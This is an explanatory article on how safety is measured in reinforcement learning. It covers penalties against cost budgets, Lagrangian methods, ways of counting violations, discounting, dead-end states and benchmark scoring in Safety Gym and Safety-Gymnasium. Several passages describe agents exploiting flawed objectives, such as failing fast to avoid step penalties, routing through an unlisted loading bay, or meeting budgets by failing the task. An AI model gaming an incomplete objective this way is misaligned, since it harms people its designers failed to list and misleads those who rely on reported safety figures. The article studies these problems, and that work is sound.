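# Measuring safety in reinforcement learning: violation rates, reward per violation and tail risk

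## What does safe reinforcement learning try to achieve, and why is reward not enough to measure it?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. Safe reinforcement learning deals with problems in which some of those actions can do harm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected return where it also matters that the system performs reasonably or respects safety constraints, during learning, after deployment, or both. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gives robotics, navigation and power systems as typical settings.

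In reinforcement learning, the *agent* is the software that makes the decisions. At each *step* it observes the *state* of its surroundings (for a warehouse robot, roughly where the robot, the shelves and the people are), takes an *action*, and receives a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes that rule. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and the *return* is the total reward over an episode. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor; with a factor of 1, the return is a plain sum. The return varies between episodes because the surroundings, and often the policy, are partly random, so the usual objective is the average return, called the expected return.

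Researchers agree less about what "safe" means. Gu, Yang and colleagues list several definitions in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*: an agent is safe if it never reaches states that humans have labelled unsafe, if it acts as humans want, or if it can always return to where it was. The first definition fits most naturally with counting failures. The designer declares certain states prohibited, and at every step the environment outputs a *cost* separate from the reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei used the simplest version of this in Safety Gym, their suite of simulated robot tasks. By default, the cost is 1 on a step where the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise.

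### Why average return hides rare, severe failures

A failure is rare when the great majority of episodes contain none, and severe when a single occurrence outweighs a lot of ordinary reward. If the reward has no term for the harm, the average return does not reflect it. Less obviously, the average return can obscure the harm even when the reward includes a large penalty for it.

Suppose a robot scores 100 in every ordinary episode, but in one episode out of 1,000 it hits someone and scores −1,000. Its average return is 98.9, which ranks it above a careful robot that scores 98 every time and never hits anyone. The collisions lower the reckless robot's average by about one point, too little for most people to notice on a learning curve, and a test of 100 episodes would probably contain no collision.

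García and Fernández make the same point with an example from Heger, who compared two policies in a three-state problem. Leaving aside a later term common to both, the first policy has an average return of 311 and a worst outcome of 44, while the second has an average and a worst outcome of 310. Someone who ranks the policies by expected return would choose the first, gaining one point on average but losing 266 in the worst case, and couldn't see this trade-off from the averages alone.

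### A warehouse robot with three policies

A hypothetical warehouse robot carries goods in episodes of 1,000 steps, and its reward reflects deliveries. The prohibited states are the walkways reserved for people, and each entry into a walkway is a violation. For simplicity, each entry lasts one step, so each violation adds 1 to the cost. Training has produced three candidate policies.

| Policy | Average return per episode | Average violations per episode | Steps per violation | Score at a penalty of 10 | Score at a penalty of 100 | Score at a penalty of 1,000 |
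|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 9.9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 49 | 40 | −50 |
| C | 90 | 1 | 1,000 | 80 | −10 | −910 |

C has by far the highest return, but it also enters a walkway about once an episode, a hundred times as often as A. Whether that should disqualify it depends on the objective, and researchers use three main kinds. In the notation for these objectives, R is the return of an episode, C is its total cost (not the C compared with A above), and E is an average over episodes.

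**Subtract a penalty for each violation:** maximise E(R) − λ × E(C).

λ (lambda) is the penalty for one unit of cost, which here is one violation. Policies B and C tie when 90 − λ = 50 − 0.1λ, which gives λ ≈ 44. A and B tie when 50 − 0.1λ = 10 − 0.01λ, which gives λ ≈ 444. C ranks first when λ is below about 44, B when λ is between about 44 and 444, and A when λ is above about 444.

**Maximise return within a cost budget:** maximise E(R) subject to E(C) ≤ d.

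Here d is the budget, the highest expected cost per episode that still counts as safe. A problem in this form is called a *constrained Markov decision process*, and the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. With d = 0.2, the warehouse has to drop C, and B earns more than the other remaining policy.

But the budget applies to the average cost, so an expected cost of 0.2 could mean one violation in every fifth episode or 200 violations in one episode out of 1,000. Gu and colleagues also describe a probabilistic version, which requires the total cost to stay under a limit with at least a stated probability.

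**Optimise a risk measure:** maximise, for example, the average return within the worst 1% of episodes (the conditional value at risk).

The table cannot settle which policy would win on this objective, since that depends on how returns spread around their averages.

### How a Lagrangian method turns a price into a budget

The penalty and the budget look like different philosophies, but a standard piece of optimisation theory connects them. Form the expression

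L = E(R) − λ × (E(C) − d)

and let the agent choose its policy to make L large while an opponent chooses λ ≥ 0 to make it small. If a policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can raise λ without limit and drive L as low as it likes. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than set λ to zero, and L is then just the return. The best policy in this game is therefore the best policy within the budget. For any fixed λ, meanwhile, L differs from the penalty objective only by the constant λd, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on it.

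A *Lagrangian method* alternates between the two players. It trains the policy for a while at the current price, measures the cost, and updates the price. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library, gives the rule as

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

where η (eta) is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation: it rises while cost is over budget and can fall once the policy is safely under it. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out.

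In the warehouse example, suppose that d = 0.2, η = 10, λ starts at 0, and the agent always switches at once to the best policy for the current λ. It starts with C, whose cost is 0.8 over budget, so λ rises by 8 per update until it reaches 48. This is above the threshold of 44.4, so the agent switches to B. B is 0.1 under budget, so λ falls by 1 per update until it reaches 44, where the agent switches back to C. One update with C raises λ to 52, eight updates with B bring it back to 44, and the cycle repeats forever.

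Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that this cycle of oscillation and overshoot makes agents break their constraints during training. They treated the update of λ as a controller that responds only to accumulated excess cost, and added terms for the current excess and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them, also to reduce oscillation. According to the OmniSafe documentation, users still have to set the starting value and step size of λ by hand, and large values tend to lower reward while small ones risk violations.

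Over nine rounds of the cycle, though, the agent uses C once and B eight times. The average cost is (1 + 8 × 0.1) / 9 = 0.2, exactly the budget, and the average return is about 54.4, better than B's 50. If the warehouse may mix policies, this mixture is the right choice, because it beats all three pure ones. This is typical of constrained problems. Zadorojniy, Osogami and Davidovich state in *A Rigorous Risk-aware Linear Approach to Extended Markov Ratio Decision Processes* that, under mild conditions, some best policy for a given level of risk either involves no randomness or randomises between two actions in a single state, and that the best achievable reward is a piecewise linear function of the risk.

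No fixed value of λ makes that mixture the only best policy. At λ = 44.4, B and C tie, so every mixture of them ties too, including C alone, which is at five times the budget. Csaba Szepesvári makes this argument in general form in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). A problem with one reward always has a best policy without randomness, but in a constrained problem every best policy may be random, so even the ideal multiplier does not turn the constrained problem into an equivalent one with a single reward.

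Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give an example of this problem in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. It can stay in a region or return to base, but it cannot stay at base. Choosing each move by flipping a fair coin solves the problem. Suppose instead that the agent receives a reward of 1 per step at base and some fixed reward per step in each region. If both regions' rewards are above 1, it can settle in one region and never leave. If both are below 1, it returns to base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the regions. If both are exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the reward does not favour the required one. The researchers instead keep adjusting the multipliers while the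 agent operates and include their current values in the agent's state. They prove that the resulting behaviour meets the requirements in the long run and is nearly optimal, even though the policy at any single moment need not be. This complicates measuring safety, because a policy saved at an arbitrary moment in the warehouse's cycle is either B or C.

### Constraints against fixed penalties

Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements should be constraints. One of their two objections to fixed penalties is that no designer can check in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. In the warehouse example, lowering the penalty λ from 400 to 50 changes nothing, while lowering it from 50 to 40 multiplies violations by ten. A designer could find the useful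 range (44 to 444) only from the finished table, which nobody has before training.

Recent results support the complaint. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks. The largest multiplier that kept average return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. These values show how much penalty each task tolerates, not which penalty is correct, but the thirtyfold spread suggests that a single value is unlikely to suit every task. In another area of deep learning, Ramirez and colleagues report that it took seven full training runs to adjust a penalty so that at least half of a network's parameters were zero.

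The other complaint is that a penalty can eventually produce a safe policy without requiring safe behaviour during training. Ray and colleagues say that constraints solve both problems, which seems to overstate how well they solve this one. A constrained formulation can state the requirement for the whole of training, but the methods most people use to meet constraints show the oscillations that Stooke and colleagues describe.

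Ramirez and colleagues also argue for constraints on grounds of accountability. An outsider can check a claim of "at most 0.2 violations per episode", and relaxing it to 0.5 visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty from 50 to 40 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. They also show that some acceptable solutions cannot be reached with any penalty. For example, a fourth warehouse policy that earns 60 with 0.4 violations would beat B only if λ is below 33 and C only if λ is above 50. No penalty would select it, even though it is the best choice available with a budget of 0.4 and no mixing. They think penalties may be more appropriate when a quantity is a soft preference or one goal among several.

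A more basic objection is that constraints only move the difficulty, because someone still has to write the cost function. An agent that stays within the limits set by a badly written one can still do harm. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. They also conjecture, plausibly, that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a cost for striking a human makes sense whatever the robot is building.

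### The case for a single reward

The opposing view starts from Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, that every goal and purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what one must accept for this to hold. A goal, in their treatment, is a ranking of possible histories and of gambles between histories. They prove that one reward, with a suitable discount, captures the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

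- Completeness: any two gambles can be compared.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a gamble between X and Z is better than the same gamble between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same event in front of two histories scales the strength of preference between them by a fixed factor, the discount for that event.

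The first four are the classical axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, so a goal that no single reward can express must violate a condition that many people consider part of being rational.

A drawback of budgets is that constrained problems can violate independence and continuity, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. The same happens in the warehouse. With a budget of 0.2 violations, B is better than C. But if a lottery runs policy A nine times in ten, using B for the tenth run gives an average return of 14 with 0.019 violations, while using C gives 18 with 0.109. Both are within budget, so C is now better. This violates independence, because B and C haven't changed and the people on the walkway during the tenth run face the same robot as before. Continuity fails at the edge of the budget. The mixture of B and C that averages exactly 0.2 violations is better than B,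 and B is better than C, so continuity requires some gamble between that mixture and C to be exactly as good as B. No such gamble exists, because adding any chance of C to the mixture breaks the budget.

This is a serious objection to budgets wherever each violation is a harm in itself. Ray and colleagues defend thresholds by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer. That argument fits a temperature limit but fits injuries poorly. Under a budget of 0.2, a policy earning 51 with 0.19 violations beats B, even though it commits nearly twice the violations for one extra point of return. A penalty per violation would count every violation, including those within the budget.

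A single reward can also include a cost budget, provided the agent keeps track of the cost it has already accumulated. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises trajectories that exceed the budget. With a large enough penalty, every optimal policy stays within the budget, though it is not guaranteed to earn the most reward of the policies that do. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) multiplies the reward by a weight that stays near 1 while the estimated total cost is well under budget, reaches zero at the budget and turns sharply negative beyond it. In both methods, the designer still has to set the budget.

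To use a single reward, someone has to decide how many deliveries an intrusion on a walkway is worth, and reasonable people will differ by more than the factor of ten between 44 and 444. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that encoding a goal as reward rules out goods that cannot be compared or lack a common measure.

That disagreement is a reason to report return and violations separately, even if one accepts all five axioms. Readers can then apply a penalty of 30 or 300 per violation, or set a limit on violations, which they can't do with a single penalised score. With a penalty of 100, policy B scores 40, but so does a robot that earns 140 and enters a walkway once in every episode.

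## What counts as a violation, and how is its rate calculated?

Reporting violations separately from return requires deciding what to count. The warehouse example avoided most of this difficulty by assuming that each entry into a walkway lasts one step. If a robot stalls on a walkway for 50 steps, that could count as one violation or 50, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two agents.

### Four ways to count

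Call the set of prohibited states F. At each step t, the indicator cost c(t) is 1 if the agent's state is in F and 0 otherwise. For episodes of T steps, this one signal gives four different measures:

- **Visit rate:** E(c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T)) / T, the share of steps spent in F.
- **Entry rate:** E(number of steps where c(t) = 1 and c(t−1) = 0) / T, with c(0) taken as 0. Dividing by episodes or hours instead of steps gives entries per episode or per hour.
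- **Violation probability:** P(c(t) = 1 for at least one t), the chance that an episode contains any violation.
- **Expected discounted cost:** E(γc(1) + γ²c(2) + … + γ^T c(T)), where γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways to write a safety constraint. The last two measures in the list each appear in one of these formulations. Another formulation lets the limit change from step to step, which suits a car on a road where the speed limit varies.

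Suppose two agents each run ten episodes of 1,000 steps. Agent 1 enters F in three episodes, staying for 50 steps in one and for a single step in each of the other two. Agent 2 enters F for a single step in every episode.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in prohibited states | 52 | 10 |
| Visit rate | 0.52% | 0.10% |
| Separate entries | 3 | 10 |
| Entries per 1,000 steps | 0.3 | 1 |
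| Episodes with a violation | 30% | 100% |

Agent 1's violation rate per step is 5.2 times agent 2's, yet agent 1 violates in 30% of episodes, while agent 2 violates in all of them. Which figure matters most depends on the harm. If the harm grows with time, as when a motor overheats, the visit rate comes closest to measuring it. If the harm happens on contact, entries matter more. If a single breach ruins the run, say by contaminating a sterile room, the share of episodes with a violation matters most.

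Some of these numbers also depend on choices unrelated to the agent's behavior. A robot that jitters on the edge of a walkway and is in F on every other time step logs 25 entries in 50 steps, though a bystander would see one incident. A tester can merge entries that fall within a second of each other, but should state the rule. Halving the duration of each time step roughly halves entries per step but leaves entries per hour unchanged.

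Violation probability depends heavily on episode length. An agent with an independent 0.1% chance of a single-step entry at every step violates in about 10% of 100-step episodes and about 63% of 1,000-step episodes. Agent 2 has practically the same entry rate, but reaches 100% only because it makes exactly one entry in each episode.

### When the measures coincide

Every episode with a violation has at least one entry, and every entry takes up at least one step. So

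violation probability ≤ expected entries per episode ≤ expected prohibited steps per episode.

Violation probability is hard to constrain directly because it isn't a sum of costs over steps, so researchers often limit the expected number of prohibited steps instead. Wachi and colleagues explain that this works because the violation probability is never greater than that expected number. If the expected number is at most 0.05, the violation probability is at most 5%.

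The shortcut is safe but can rule out acceptable agents. An agent that enters F in one episode out of 100, and then stays for 50 steps, has a violation probability of 1%. But it averages 0.5 prohibited steps per episode, ten times the limit, so it fails the shortcut's test.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that the two limits are not equivalent, and they extend a training method to constrain the probability itself. The constraint scores each episode by whether every state in it was safe. The scores from many episodes give an estimate of how a small change in the policy would change the probability. The researchers deployed policies trained with this method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but they acknowledge that the practical version does not meet all the assumptions of their theory.

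The measures become equal, apart from the choice of denominator, if no episode can contain more than one prohibited step. The simplest way to ensure this is to end the episode at the first violation. Geibel and Wysotzki, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005), define risk as the probability of entering an *error state*, which ends the episode. They then show that this probability is also an expected cost. The agent incurs a cost of 1 when it leaves an error state for a dummy state where nothing further happens, and every other cost is 0. An episode's total cost is therefore 1 if it contains an error and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost equals the probability that an episode contains an error.

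Geibel and Wysotzki's motivating example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. A large negative reward for explosions, like any fixed penalty, would leave the designer unsure how likely an explosion was. The variability of the return doesn't indicate this either, because they found that a policy heading for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one heading for the goal as fast as possible.

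Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use the same construction for robots. They train a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the future cost of taking an action in a given state. Writing Q for this estimate and c for the current cost, the critic learns to satisfy

Q(now) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E(Q(next)).

The factor (1 − c) removes everything after the first violation. If γ is 1, Q is the probability that the agent will ever violate the constraint. If γ is below 1, the first violation counts for less the later it happens, so Q is smaller than that probability.

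Ending episodes early also affects the other measures. Suppose agent 2 always violates at step 500. If its episodes stop there, it commits ten violations in 5,000 steps instead of 10,000, so its rate per step doubles although its behaviour has not changed. Agent 1's 50-step stay shrinks to one step. Agent 1 previously had 5.2 times as many prohibited steps as agent 2, but now it has 3 and agent 2 has 10.

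Early termination can also change what the agent learns. Thananjeyan and colleagues treat it as a move to a safe state that gives zero reward from then on. If ordinary steps give positive reward, ending the episode early adds a penalty for failing. But many tasks subtract a little reward at every step to encourage speed. In those tasks, the agent can avoid further losses by failing quickly, so the termination rule can create an incentive to fail that the constraint has to outweigh.

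### How discounting distorts the count

Researchers often discount costs during training because it simplifies the mathematics. For example, Wachi and colleagues note that Lagrangian methods can incorporate cost directly into the reward if both use the same discount factor.

Discounted cost is a misleading measure of safety in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has a weight of 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. An agent that is certain to commit exactly one violation, at step 500, therefore satisfies a discounted-cost limit of 0.01, which a reader could easily mistake for a 1% chance of failure. The same is true if the violation comes at any step after 458. The weight at step 500 rises to 0.61 with γ = 0.999 and to 0.95 with γ = 0.9999.

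When costs are discounted, the timing of violations can also reverse a comparison. If agent 1's three entries all begin at step 900 and agent 2's ten all happen at step 500, their average discounted costs with γ = 0.99 are about 0.0005 and 0.0066, respectively. Agent 1's discounted cost is about 13 times lower than agent 2's, even though its visit rate is 5.2 times higher.

When the discount applies to success, the error goes in the other direction. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study tasks where an agent has to reach a goal without entering an unsafe state, as when a warehouse vehicle drives to a loading dock among workers. Their basic method learns a lower bound on the probability of success, but a run that succeeds at step T contributes only about γ^T to it. With γ = 0.99, a vehicle that always arrives safely at step 500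 would get a bound of roughly 0.0066, which is valid but far too low to be useful. Pan and colleagues correct for this with a compensation factor, the average of γ^T over successful runs. The correction relies on an approximation, so the corrected figure is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

The easy solution is to leave out the discount when reporting results. Ray and colleagues do this in their Safety Gym experiments, where the budget applies to an episode's undiscounted cost. When episodes have a fixed length, there is little reason to do anything else, whatever discount the training algorithm used.

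### States from which failure is unavoidable

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. If it is 20 metres from a wall and cannot swerve, it will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls such states *dead-ends*. It divides all states into failures, dead-ends and safe states, and shows how a critic can tell them apart. It assumes that the environment has no randomness, and that failure comes within some number of steps, H, of entering a dead-end. From a dead-end, every policy then has a discounted future cost of at least γ^(H−1). From a safe state, the best policy has a future cost of zero. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the minimum cost from a dead-end is about 0.91, because discounting over so few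 steps reduces it only slightly. A suitable threshold can therefore separate dead-ends from safe states.

This works only if the critic evaluates the best available policy. The critic in Recovery RL estimates the risk of the agent's current behaviour, so many harmless states look dangerous while the agent is untrained. Zhang and colleagues compare this critic to a beginner who drives off several narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are very dangerous. Their own critic evaluates a separate recovery policy, trained only to avoid failure. If that policy is good enough, the dead-ends their critic identifies depend on the car and the road, not on the driver's current skill.

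Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, use an older term for the same idea, *viability*. Their toy example is a spaceship hovering above the ground, where gravity gets stronger lower down. It has five possible states, numbered 1 to 5, and state 5 is a crash. In state 4 the ship has not crashed, but its thrusters can no longer prevent it from crashing. In state 3 exactly one action avoids a crash. The ship can repeat that action forever but can never get back to states 1 and 2, so state 3 is safe by this definition and unsafe by the definition that requires an agent to be able to return to where it was. Heim and colleagues also use the number of actions that keep the ship viable as a graded measure of safety, by which state 3 is viable but precarious.

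A dead-end is a state from which failure is unavoidable. If episodes run long enough, counting dead-ends as violations makes almost no difference to the violation probability, because every dead-end leads to a failure anyway. Counting the dead-end and the crash separately would count one mistake twice. The choice matters when an episode ends between the two. If only crashes count, a car that is 20 metres from a wall and can no longer avoid it when its episode ends at step 1,000 is recorded as safe.

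The best rule is probably to count only actual failures, but to let each episode run for another H steps before declaring it safe. If the episode can't be extended, a tester could count any dead-end at the cut-off as a failure. Dead-ends are more useful for prevention and diagnosis, since the mistake that caused the crash happened when the car entered the dead-end, and no decision in the final 20 metres could have prevented it.

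Both rules get harder to apply when the environment is random. A car on ice might have a 2% chance of stopping in time, so its position is not strictly hopeless. Pan and colleagues choose a probability p and separate the states from which some policy can succeed with probability at least p from all the others. The number of dead-ends then depends on p. Counting them also requires knowing how the system moves, and Heim and colleagues note that the usual methods for computing viable states need accurate models. Their own method needs no model, but it learns partly from failures and cannot guarantee safety while it is still learning.

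### Two definitions from 2026

Papers define "violation rate" differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, run 100 evaluation episodes by default and report the share in which the agents incur any safety penalty. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports the share of training episodes whose total cost exceeds a budget. Even on the same episodes, the two rates could differ widely, because an episode that incurs some cost but stays within the budget counts as a violation only under the first definition.

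The budget definition can give a violation rate of zero to an agent that is regularly unsafe. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, one agent has a violation rate of 0.00% on a simulated task called AntButton, with an average cost of 4.15 per episode. On another task, CarButton, one agent exceeded the budget in almost every episode, by 58 on average, and had an average cost of 83, which implies a budget of about 25. If the same budget applied to AntButton, essentially no episode there had a cost above 25, so at least about 17% of episodes must have included some cost to bring the average to 4.15. The AntButton agent's violation rate under the any-breach definition would then be at least that high, and could be 100%.

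The any-breach definition has the opposite weakness, since a rate of 100% could mean one prohibited step per episode or 500. When the safety penalty is continuous, Wang and colleagues count any value above zero as a violation, so even the slightest breach raises the rate as much as a serious one.

The prohibited sets differ as well. In their Half Cheetah task, a simulated runner has to avoid crashing into randomly placed walls, but the cost is 1 whenever it is less than 9 units from a wall, so a violation may not involve a collision. Some of the easier tasks in Safety Gym, by contrast, don't count every collision. According to Ray and colleagues, the level 1 tasks in which a robot drives to a goal contain a vase that it can hit at no cost, and those in which it pushes a box contain a pillar that it can hit at no cost. Treating violation rates as collision rates would therefore overestimate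 collisions in the Half Cheetah task and underestimate them in these Safety Gym tasks.

### Errors in the list of prohibited states

Those gaps are deliberate simplifications, but a designer can leave similar gaps by accident. The most serious objection to violation rates is that they cover only the states someone thought to prohibit.

Suppose the warehouse's list of prohibited areas includes the walkways but omits the loading bay, where people also stand. Training teaches the robot to avoid the walkways, and the quickest alternative route may run through the bay. If it does, measured violations fall while collisions rise. Comparisons between policies would still hold if every policy split its intrusions between the two places in the same proportion, because the measured rate would then be too low by a constant factor. Training with the list can change that proportion, so an incomplete list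 is more misleading for an agent trained with it than for one trained without it.

Research on safety critics partly supports the reply from Ray and colleagues that algorithms can learn costs and reuse them across tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues train a safety critic on recorded violations, which can come from a robot's experience on other tasks, without assuming access to the true cost function. Zhang and colleagues say their recovery policy can work alongside other task policies without further tuning, presumably as long as the robot and its surroundings stay the same. Heim and colleagues start without knowing which states are failures.

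In all three cases, though, something still labels the failures. The algorithm from Heim and colleagues receives a signal after every step that indicates whether the system has just failed. These methods learn which states and actions lead to a failure, which is difficult to work out by hand, but they do not learn what should count as one. If nobody labels an intrusion into the loading bay, the critic will treat the bay as safe, and the error will carry over to every task that reuses the critic. Learning a cost function from human judgements could in principle supply the missing label, but only if the people judging see the robot in the bay and object.

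Learned boundaries also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues compared their method with one that uses a learned barrier function, meant to keep agents inside a safe region. The barrier method kept violations reasonably low but tended to be too cautious. They suggest that errors in the learned function can distort the region the agents treat as safe.

False alarms can greatly inflate the measured rate of a rare failure. Suppose an agent is in a prohibited state on one step in 10,000, and a learned detector catches every such step but also flags 0.1% of the safe ones. In 10,000 steps it flags about 11, of which 10 are false alarms, so the reported visit rate is about 11 times too high. A new policy that eliminated every real violation would lower the reported rate by only about 9%. The detector might still be useful in training, where some excess caution is acceptable, but a person would have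 to check the flagged steps before anyone published a rate.

An easier improvement is to publish the counts for each type of violation. Safety Gym already outputs a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object that has a constraint, along with a combined figure. With separate counts, a reader who thinks touching a vase is harmless, or matters less than hitting a moving object, can recalculate the rate. This does not help with hazards the designers never recorded. Someone has to watch what the agent does to find those.

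## How do the standard benchmarks score safety, and what have they found?

A benchmark fixes the hazards and the rule for counting violations in advance, so researchers can compare algorithms without first agreeing on what a violation is. The usual protocol comes from Safety Gym. Later benchmarks have kept its cost limit of 25 per episode, even where the episodes and costs are quite different.

### The Safety Gym protocol

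Safety Gym has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot's task is to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. It may have to avoid dangerous areas on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, or buttons that it should not press. Every combination of robot and task has one version with nothing to avoid, one with some unsafe elements and one with many. The last two versions make up 18 environments with constraints. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

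In their experiments, Ray and colleagues merged the separate costs for each hazard into one signal, so an unsafe step has a cost of 1 however many hazards it involves. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the cost budget is 25. Ray and colleagues chose that budget for their own experiments. Safety Gym doesn't set one, and they say the choice is up to the human designer. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three seeds per environment.

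Their ranking rule puts every agent that exceeds the budget below every agent that meets it. If two agents meet the budget and have trained for equally long, one ranks above the other when it has a higher return and no higher training cost rate, or a lower training cost rate and no lower return. If each is better on one measure, the rule doesn't rank them.

This means an agent that exceeds the budget even slightly ranks below every agent that stays within it, regardless of reward. For example, an agent that earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 26 ranks below one that earns no reward at a cost of 24.

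To average over environments, Ray and colleagues compare each algorithm with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that here ignores cost. They divide the algorithm's return by PPO's, and they do the same with excess cost, the amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget:

normalised excess cost = max(0, cost − 25) / (PPO's cost − 25).

If PPO has a cost of 225 in some environment, an agent with a cost of 65 scores 40/200 = 0.2. These are the averages over all 18 environments:

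| Algorithm | Return relative to PPO | Excess cost relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |

TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) also ignores cost. The two Lagrangian versions add an adjustable penalty for cost, while CPO (constrained policy optimisation) recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update. CPO kept 78% of PPO's return but also 59% of PPO's excess cost, so it ranks below both Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors. The result contradicts the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, even though Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers.

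The Lagrangian methods also ended some runs over budget. Their average score of 0.026 shows this, because runs below budget count as zero and cannot offset runs above it. In an environment where PPO has a cost of 225, a score of 0.026 is about 5 over budget. Ray and colleagues accept averages "within noise of zero", which is more lenient than their rule for individual agents.

Those averages also combine results from very different robots. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of PPO's return with Point, 37% with Car and 5% with Doggo, while PPO-Lagrangian kept none of it with Doggo. Unconstrained algorithms did learn to walk with Doggo, so the robot alone doesn't explain the low returns. The constrained agents met the budget with Doggo mostly by failing at the task.

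### Cost relative to the budget

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the suite on physics software that still receives updates. They added two more robots, tasks in which a robot must run without breaking a speed limit, camera observations, problems with several agents, and a library of 16 algorithms. They kept the budget of 25 but changed the score to

normalised cost = average cost / budget,

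so that 1 means exactly on budget and 2 means twice the budget. Unlike Safety Gym's excess cost, this also shows how far below the budget an agent is.

On the six single-agent speed-limit tasks, PPO's normalised cost ranged from 6.6 to 38. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98% and the return by 45%. They also report that all the constrained algorithms had average costs within the limit, which is true across the six tasks but not on every task. For example, TRPO-Lagrangian averages 0.98 but has a normalised cost of 2.38 on the humanoid.

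The 20 navigation tasks were harder. PPO-Lagrangian met the budget on 14 of them, the most of the eight constrained algorithms compared. CPO met it on 8, and FOCOPS, which bounds the expected cost of each policy update, met it on 7. But PPO-Lagrangian often gave up much of the return to meet the budget. On the three button tasks where it met the budget, it earned at most 9% of PPO's return.

A high return relative to PPO's can reflect a weak baseline, though. On one task in which Point pushes a box, a constrained algorithm called RCPO achieved 5.3 times PPO's return at a normalised cost of 0.94, presumably because PPO had learned the task badly.

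Normalised cost is also the usual score in *offline* benchmarks, where an agent learns from recorded episodes without acting during training. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested their method, B2R, on 38 such tasks. Earlier methods of this type train the agent with a label showing how much cost remains in each recorded episode, then set that label to the budget when the agent starts to act. Few recorded episodes have a cost close to the budget, so the agent has little to imitate. B2R discards the episodes that exceed the budget and relabels the rest to start at the full budget, so the agent can learn from all of them. With a budget of 20, an episode with a total cost of 5 starts with a label of 20 and ends with 15 left over.

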